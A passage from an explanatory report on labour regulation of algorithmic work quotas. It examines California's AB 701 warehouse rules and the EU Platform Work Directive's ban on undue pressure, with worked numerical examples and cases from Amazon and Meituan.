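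California's law also requires state agencies to notify the Labor Commissioner when a warehouse or employer has an injury rate at least 1.5 times the industry average. The Commissioner then decides whether to investigate. This works poorly for a company that dominates the industry, because its own injuries raise the average. Suppose one company employs half of all warehouse workers and has twice the injury rate of other companies. The industry average is then 1.5 times the other companies' rate, and the company is only 33% above it. The company as a whole would reach the threshold only at three times the other companies' rate, although its worst warehouses could reach it sooner.

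Workers can also start a case themselves. If they believe a quota made them miss a break or work unsafely, they can ask for 90 days of their own speed data, and the employer must provide it within 21 days. The law presumes retaliation if the employer punishes a worker within 90 days of their first such request in a year. A worker could use the data to compare their output on days when they took every break with the quota for those days.

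A fall in injuries after 2022 would not by itself show that AB 701 worked, since Amazon's figures show a national decline that began earlier. A fair evaluation would compare changes at covered warehouses in California with changes at similar warehouses in states without a quota law. It would also measure the pace of work, because better equipment could reduce injuries while quotas stayed the same.

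### Giving "undue pressure" a number

A solver can't obey the Platform Work Directive's ban on undue pressure until somebody translates it into something measurable. For delivery riders, one possibility is to require that a rider who obeys traffic law be late on no more than 5% of trips:

$$P(T > L) \le 0.05,$$

where $T$ is the time a lawful trip takes and $L$ is the limit. In the earlier fictitious example, lawful trips took 35 minutes on average. If they also have a standard deviation of 5 minutes and follow a normal distribution, $L$ must be at least 43 minutes. Under the 31-minute limit that the ratchet produced, a lawful rider would have been late on about 79% of trips.

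The directive doesn't set the 5% figure, and a platform that chose its own could pick one that changed nothing. But the platform must assess health risks and consult workers' representatives, which gives the representatives a chance to negotiate the figure. Inspectors and courts could later decide that the figure was too lenient.

Any single number also leaves out other kinds of pressure. Human Rights Watch cites a 2026 survey of more than 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. A generous time limit on each order would do little to help someone who has to work that long to pay the rent.

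The main argument for keeping a general ban on undue pressure vague is that a court can consider pay, hours and time limits together, including burdens that nobody foresaw. Scheduling software also can't plan right up to a limit that isn't exactly defined. The disadvantage is that a rider may have to endure the pressure, and perhaps an accident, before a court calls it undue. A fixed numerical limit protects riders from the first day, but only against the burden it measures. Using both would be safer, with numerical limits in the software and the general ban for whatever they miss.

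### What workers can do with disclosure

Telling workers how a system works doesn't change its objective. If the fictitious repair team were run by a platform that maximised same-day calls, the platform's written description might list same-day calls as its one main parameter. The description would be accurate, but the engineers would still drive 26 hours a week and would have to notice for themselves that travel was missing from it.

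Disclosure helps when workers can act on it. The directive gives platform workers' representatives a right to be consulted and, at larger platforms, to have an expert whom the company pays for. The expert could ask for the same schedule with travel included, but the platform may still refuse.

An evaluation every two years could also come too late to catch a change while it is happening. One Meituan station's limit for a 3 km delivery fell from 60 minutes to 38 between 2016 and 2018. Platforms must give advance notice of changes that affect working conditions, but it is unclear whether this covers a model that recalculates its time limits from new data every day.

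Warehouse quotas can move in the same way. Amazon says it bases its expectations on what each site's team achieves in a given week, adjusted for the season, and considers them reasonable because most people meet them. According to the Senate staff, its software also flags the slowest 5% of workers in some jobs for discipline. Together, these practices could keep raising expectations as workers speed up to avoid being flagged. In October 2020 the software flagged only people who were also below half the expected rate, which would weaken the effect, but the staff could not establish whether that condition still applied. Under AB 701, an employer can't discipline workers for missing a new quota before disclosing it, but it may raise the quota every week as long as workers can still take their breaks and work safely.
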